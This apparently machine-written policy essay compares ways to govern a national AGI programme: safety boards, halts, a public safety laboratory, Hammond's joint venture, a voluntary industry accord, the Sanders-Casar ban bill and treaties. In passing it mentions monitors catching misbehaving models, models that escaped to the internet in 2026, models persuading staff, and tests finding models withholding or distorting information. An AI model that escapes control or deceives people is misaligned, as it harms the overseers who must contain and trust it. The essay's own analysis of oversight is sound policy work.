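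Safety oversight of a secret programme can be partly public. GAO found that the nuclear board keeps inspectors at five weapons sites, including Los Alamos, and posts their weekly safety reports on its website. An AI project could publish how many halts it called, how long they lasted and how many safety cases its own board rejected, without revealing how to build a model. Congress should ask questions if a year passes with no halts and no rejections.

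Inspectors need access as well as a right to publish, and the people they inspect can withdraw that access. Exchange Monitor's *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access* reports that the nuclear safety board's dispute with the Energy Department over access to staff and records appears to have resumed, four years after an agreement seemed to settle it.

A funding lapse can also leave contractors working with less government oversight. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told the energy secretary that during a lapse in the 2026 fiscal year, the government furloughed most federal employees of the agency that runs the nuclear weapons complex, while the agency's contractors continued nuclear operations. The board continued its own oversight. An AI contractor should not be able to train a frontier model while the officials who supervise it are furloughed.

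### When nobody can write a safety case

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the project should never pass a checkpoint without a convincing safety case, and that engineers may be able to train very advanced models before they can write such a case for them. These claims are hard to combine with a race, and she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary and that following her rules would delay AGI.

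A team can argue that a weaker model couldn't cause serious damage, or that monitors would catch it if it tried. Both arguments become less convincing as models improve. For a model much more capable than its supervisors, the team would have to show that it wouldn't try to cause harm. Researchers might one day show this by understanding the model's internal workings or by mathematical proof, but they can't do either for such a system now.

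This concession is the most serious practical objection to the design, although it doesn't show that the rules are wrong. Congress would fund a project to build AGI and create a board that might have to refuse permission for years. After the third or fourth refusal, the President and the director would probably ask for a lower standard, and board members might begin to accept arguments they would once have rejected. Congress could make a long pause easier to bear by funding the staff for several years whether or not they train anything new. During a pause, they could work on better tests, verification and useful applications of models the board had already approved.

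### If a rival is reported to be ahead

The board's hardest moment would come if intelligence officers reported that China was about to build AGI while Heron was still waiting for a fourth vote. The board should first ask how reliable the report is. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less careful. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the analysts who track rivals strictly separate from the builders, who might exaggerate a threat to justify going faster.

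Suppose that, before the report, the chance that China was ahead was 10 percent. The analysts raise the alarm 80 percent of the time when China really is ahead and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that China is ahead is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

so the alarm is still more likely to be false than true. Suppose also that skipping three months of tests would raise the risk of catastrophe from 1 to 5 percent, and that if China is ahead, those three months have a 20 percent chance of deciding who finishes first. Haste then changes the winner in about 6 percent of cases (0.31 × 0.2), at the price of 4 more percentage points of catastrophe. That is worthwhile only if coming second is at least two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe. With a more reliable report or a smaller added risk, the answer could change.

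The board should not do this calculation itself, because how bad it would be to come second is a political question. A rival's progress doesn't make Heron any safer, so the board should apply the same limit as before and tell the President how much risk the missing tests would add. If Congress wants someone to be able to accept the extra risk, the law should give that power to the President alone and require a signed, written decision that leaders of both parties in Congress see before the run starts. Such an override would weaken the board, but without one, a frightened President may dismiss or ignore the board, and no one would have to state in writing how much risk the country was taking.

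The board's refusal could also help diplomacy. If the danger is real, Chinese engineers will probably meet it too. For a long American pause, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes telling China about it, offering verifiable evidence of the dangerous ability, and trying to negotiate a treaty. This is harder if China is ahead and thinks the warning is a trick, which is a good reason to start the verification project years before anyone needs it.

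### What a statute would have to fix in advance

People will argue about these rules most fiercely when a finished model is waiting for approval, so Congress should settle them before the first training run:

- The limit on each kind of risk, who may change it, and the rule that the builders must prove they are below it.
- The size of training run, the internal uses and the new permissions that need a vote.
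- Approval by four of five seats, with no temporary members and no approval by default.
- The right of any technical worker, including contractors, to start a halt, and the rule that silence never restarts a run.
- The board's own testers, processors, access and funding, and an automatic halt if a lapse in funding sends them home.
- Deadlines in days for answering dissent, and protection for anyone who reports a danger in good faith to the board, the inspector general or Congress.
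- Whether the President can override a refusal, and what he must sign if he does.

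## The alternatives to a combined mission

A statute with all these rules would be hard to pass, and the programme it created might wait years for permission to train anything. A government can avoid that problem by separating safety work from building AGI. It can study models that others build, regulate the builders, give its own programme another goal, or negotiate limits with its rivals. These options remove much of the conflict inside a combined mission, but with most of them the government loses either speed or close access to the newest models.

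### A public laboratory for safety alone

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test the strongest models, develop ways to control them and supply expertise to a British and later an international regulator. The institute thought research and regulation had to be done together because nobody yet knew which rules would work. It also thought an underfunded laboratory would be worse than none, and gave DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a benchmark. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded later that year, does much of this testing but has no power to regulate.

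*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a cheaper American version. It would expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, and raise its budget from $10 million a year to between $67 million and $155 million. Setting up the expanded centre would cost another $155 million to $275 million. Even the highest annual figure is less than 0.2 percent of the annual cost of an Apollo-sized programme. The centre's director would become the President's principal adviser on AI risks, and could put warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials.

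Some tests require a model's weights, so the centre would need a facility cut off from outside networks and defended against the best state hackers. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 processors would be enough, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1. A centre of that size could examine a frontier model but would take at least 31 times as long as Meta to train one. This limit protects it from drifting into capability development better than a mission statement would. Sentinel has less protection against that drift, because the Blair Institute wanted it to stay close to the frontier and invent more controllable kinds of AI that could match today's methods when scaled up. If it succeeded, companies would probably use the invention to build stronger systems.

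At present such a laboratory can see a company's models only with the company's consent. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have agreed to let CAISI assess early versions of their models before release. Any of them can later stop. The Federation of American Scientists' memo only asks the White House to study whether existing laws could give CAISI access to models, or a power to demand evidence like the National Transportation Safety Board's, and to tell Congress where those laws fall short.

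Supporters can reply that a law could require companies to hand over models and records, which would be enough for testing and most research. Companies would still need their own safety engineers to work on the training itself, and somebody else would have to make sure the companies listened to those engineers.

### A joint venture led by safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist, proposed to get access by compulsion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he argued that the government should force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into a joint venture under the Energy Department or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. Officials would sort AI development into tiers, on the pattern of the safety levels for biology laboratories:

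- Green work, such as building products on existing models, would continue as before.
- Orange work, such as training a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, would require confidential disclosure, safety tests and outside audits, and the developer would have to keep the weights private.
- Red work, which includes the largest training runs, could take place only in secure government data centres.

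The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company in the United States, including those outside the venture. Hammond expected officials to move the boundaries as training methods improved. They would have had to do so, because the frontier models of 2026 are all far more powerful than GPT-4.

The venture would also do much capability development. Hammond wanted the government to train models far beyond what companies could afford, including some it had reason to believe were dangerous, and to deliberately train others to misbehave. Researchers would then learn what such models can do years before a company could build one. This puts his plan closer to a combined mission than its name suggests. Safety would be the reason for the work, but the agency would own the most powerful models in the world, and a later president could use them for another purpose.

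Expected training costs have also risen since 2023. Hammond put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money and the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so the same budget would have covered at least 120 such runs. Chessen and Martell later estimated that a single model might cost $100 billion to train by 2027. At that price, a government can't get years ahead of the companies with a few billion dollars. It would have to take over much of their computing power, which would be slower and would invite more lawsuits.

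Hammond admitted that his project might leap ahead to an uncontrollable superintelligence. He preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions, where researchers might detect a system's hostile behaviour as it happened. He reasoned that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, either everyone is doomed anyway or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting everything down.

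This leaves out the possibility that alignment is solvable but takes longer than a crash project allows. In that case the project would create a danger that slower development would have avoided. His secure data centres would help, because the models that escaped in 2026 all found a route to the internet and his data centres would have none. But a model could still persuade the staff, or a spy could recruit them.

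Hammond opposed a pause because he thought AGI would arrive anyway unless the whole world cracked down on AI research. He also opposed sweeping licences, which he thought would hamper open-source researchers without stopping criminals. Yet his red tier would allow companies to carry out their largest training runs only on government premises, which is stricter than most licences.

### Private development with outside auditors

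The Trump administration has chosen to leave development to the companies and ask them to accept checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported the result, a voluntary agreement between the President and six firms. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

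1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and afterwards, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and is responsible for seeing that the company acts on them.

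Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not a law and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also names no common auditor and no single method of testing, though the companies have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards. Until they do, two companies could pass their audits by quite different measures. Nobody outside a company can use the accord to stop a training run, because the auditor only reports and the committee belongs to the company.

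By December 3, 2026, more than two months after it was signed, the accord had mostly produced a timetable. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories that day to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a first meeting of the board committees.

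A company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Defenders of the accord can answer that all four layers will exist about four months after the signing if the companies meet their dates, while a statute might take years. They can add that Congress could later turn whatever works into law.

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but they can't choose the accounting rules. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. AI auditors have no settled rules to apply and no inspectors, and the law would have to add both. A favourable audit under the accord will therefore be weak evidence at first, but an unfavourable one could still be very useful to a board committee that wants to act.

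### A regulator with a pause and a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want compulsory limits on AI development. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on September 23, 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the most advanced development until the department had written safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Developers would have to submit plans before building advanced systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

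Unlike the old Atomic Energy Commission, the department would not have to promote the industry it regulated. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

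The scope of the proposed superintelligence ban depends on a definition that its sponsors changed within three weeks. An early summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. The version of September 23 covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This is still broader than the technical meaning of superintelligence, because a system slightly better than people in most fields would qualify. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. An AGI programme would come so close to the bill's threshold that its lawyers could hardly advise starting it.

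The bill also bans AI systems from having certain "precursor" abilities, including deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and modifying their own functions. Read literally, the ban on deception could cover models already on sale, since tests in 2025 found models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withholding or distorting information. The department would have to decide how much deception counts.

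The pause has a sharper boundary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' summary applies it to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The time it takes to reach this total is

operations / (processors × useful operations per processor per second)

If each of the processors Meta used does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16,000 of them would reach the threshold in 18 days. A cluster of 200,000, the size the Federation of American Scientists' memo gives for xAI's Colossus, would take about 35 hours. The pause would therefore stop all frontier training and many runs that would not be considered frontier in 2026.

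A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need a third as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to build would take a ninth of that, and the pause would not apply to it. The department would need the power to lower the threshold, much as Hammond expected officials to adjust his tiers.

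According to Stan, the pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had clear rules. A president who disliked the pause would have reason to staff the department quickly, but also to choose people who would write weak rules. The bill's protection would depend heavily on whom the Senate confirmed.

The usual objection to a pause is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Casar replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk, which is a good argument for regulation but doesn't address China. Sanders came closer to an answer by comparing the task to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements, and it supports export controls to hinder development abroad. But the American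 pause would start before China had agreed to anything. The pause is much easier to defend if one believes, as Katzke and Futerman do, that a country that races alone gains little.

The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of 2026, and it will expire when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Sanders and Casar wanted it to be a priority if Democrats won both chambers in November, which they did. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. On those figures, if the whole majority supported the bill, it would need four more senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. It would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives to reach the 67 and 290 votes needed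 to override a veto.

A veto is very likely, since Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence". Wiblin thinks some AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but that only another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. In the meantime, Wiblin suggests that Congress question company staff under oath and put money for CAISI into a bill that is hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. The safety laboratory therefore has much better prospects than the ban, even with the same people in Congress.

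### A national programme with another goal

A government can also run a large AI programme that doesn't aim at AGI. The Genesis Mission already applies AI to science and engineering, and Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would give nationalised laboratories a similar purpose if the leading companies failed. The best example of what such work can achieve is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which changed biology but can't hold a conversation or break into a computer.

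Narrow systems can need far less computing power. ESM3, a large protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. Casar said his bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. A programme in biology or medicine could probably continue during the pause if it kept its models specialised.

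These systems can still do harm. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A science programme therefore needs strict control over who uses its models, but there is much less reason to worry that a protein model will resist being shut down.

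Keeping the programme narrow may be harder than starting it. A team that begins with a protein model may soon want an agent to read papers, write code and plan experiments, and an agent that did all this well in every science would be close to AGI. To prevent this, a statute would have to limit the systems themselves, not just define the programme as "for science". It could, for instance, require separate approval for any agent that can work outside its assigned field.

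Critics can also rightly object that a science programme would not stop companies and rival states from building AGI, so it is no substitute for controls on them. But it can give voters some of the benefits they expect from AI without adding a state-backed race. Each benefit delivered this way weakens the argument for hurrying towards AGI.

### An international project or a negotiated limit

Rival governments could build the most powerful systems together, or agree that none of them will build certain systems. People often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that more than 20 countries fund. The Blair Institute hoped that Sentinel would grow into something like this, with Britain inviting other countries' scientists to join from the start.

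The American Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 recommended an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the United Nations, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new system was working. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, mostly inspects facilities that states own. An international AI project would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first, and China would be unlikely to join one that kept its research in an American data centre.

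A negotiated limit requires less trust, since each country keeps its own laboratories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours an international halt, while Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants a deal between Trump and Xi that both sides can verify and enforce. Trump would be hard to persuade, since in September he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

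The main technical objection is that a country could cheat in secret. Inspectors don't have to catch it at once, but they do have to catch it before the forbidden system is finished. If they have a chance q of finding a hidden project in any three-month period, their chance of finding it within t periods is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

If inspectors had a 30 percent chance of detecting a secret project in any three-month period, they would find a six-month project about 51 percent of the time, a one-year project 76 percent of the time and a two-year project 94 percent of the time. Negotiators can therefore make up for mediocre inspections by setting the limit well below the dangerous level, so that a side that cheats needs longer to reach it. Stolen weights would shorten that time, which gives both sides a reason to protect their existing models.

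Treaties can take years to negotiate. American and Soviet officials began talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that allowed each country to inspect the other's bases. Missiles were also easier to count than training runs are. If AGI is only a year or two away, a treaty that took that long would come too late, and the countries would need a simpler temporary deal, such as a cap on the largest training runs.

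### Which of them fit with a national programme

The table compares the alternatives by what a government would get from each. The entries on speed and rivals are rough judgments.

| Alternative | Access to frontier models | Independence from the builders | Speed | Effect on rivals | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety laboratory | By consent, unless a law requires it | High | About 18 months to full strength | Little alarm | Only to compel access |
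| Safety-led joint venture | Complete | Low, because it trains models itself | Years, if it needs new data centres | Could look like an attempt to win | Very probably |
| Voluntary accord with auditors | Whatever each company allows | Partial, because companies choose the auditors | Months | The race continues | No |
| Regulator with a pause and a ban | Full, if the law requires it | High | The pause is immediate, the rules slower | They may catch up or may also hold back | Yes |
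| Science or medicine programme | Little needed | It doesn't oversee the builders | Already under way | Little alarm, except over weapons work | No, apart from funding |
| International project | Complete for its members | Shared among governments | Many years | Ends the race between members | Yes, and a treaty |
| Negotiated limit | Inspectors may see sites but not models | High | Years, or less for a temporary cap | Less fear if inspections work | Probably |

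A public safety laboratory fits most easily with a national programme. It could provide the independent testers and unseen tests that the programme's board would need, and it would preserve some of that expertise if the programme closed. Outside auditors could also examine a national programme, though the government would have to give them security clearances and let them report to someone other than the director.

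A regulator could license a national programme as it would a company, but the statute would have to name federal agencies, because American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission never gained authority over most of the government's own reactors. A pause would only delay the programme. A permanent ban on superintelligence would rule out any programme that aimed to build it, and the version Sanders and Casar propose would probably rule out AGI too.

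Hammond's venture could not sensibly run alongside a separate national AGI programme, because both would need the same companies, engineers and data centres. A science programme could run alongside one, although the two would compete for money and attention. Whether international limits would allow a national AGI programme depends on where negotiators set them. A country could run one below an agreed cap, with inspectors to confirm compliance, but not if it had joined a halt.

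A government that hasn't decided about AGI can therefore start with a safety laboratory, a science programme and research on verification. All three would still be useful if it later chose a combined mission, and none would commit it to one.
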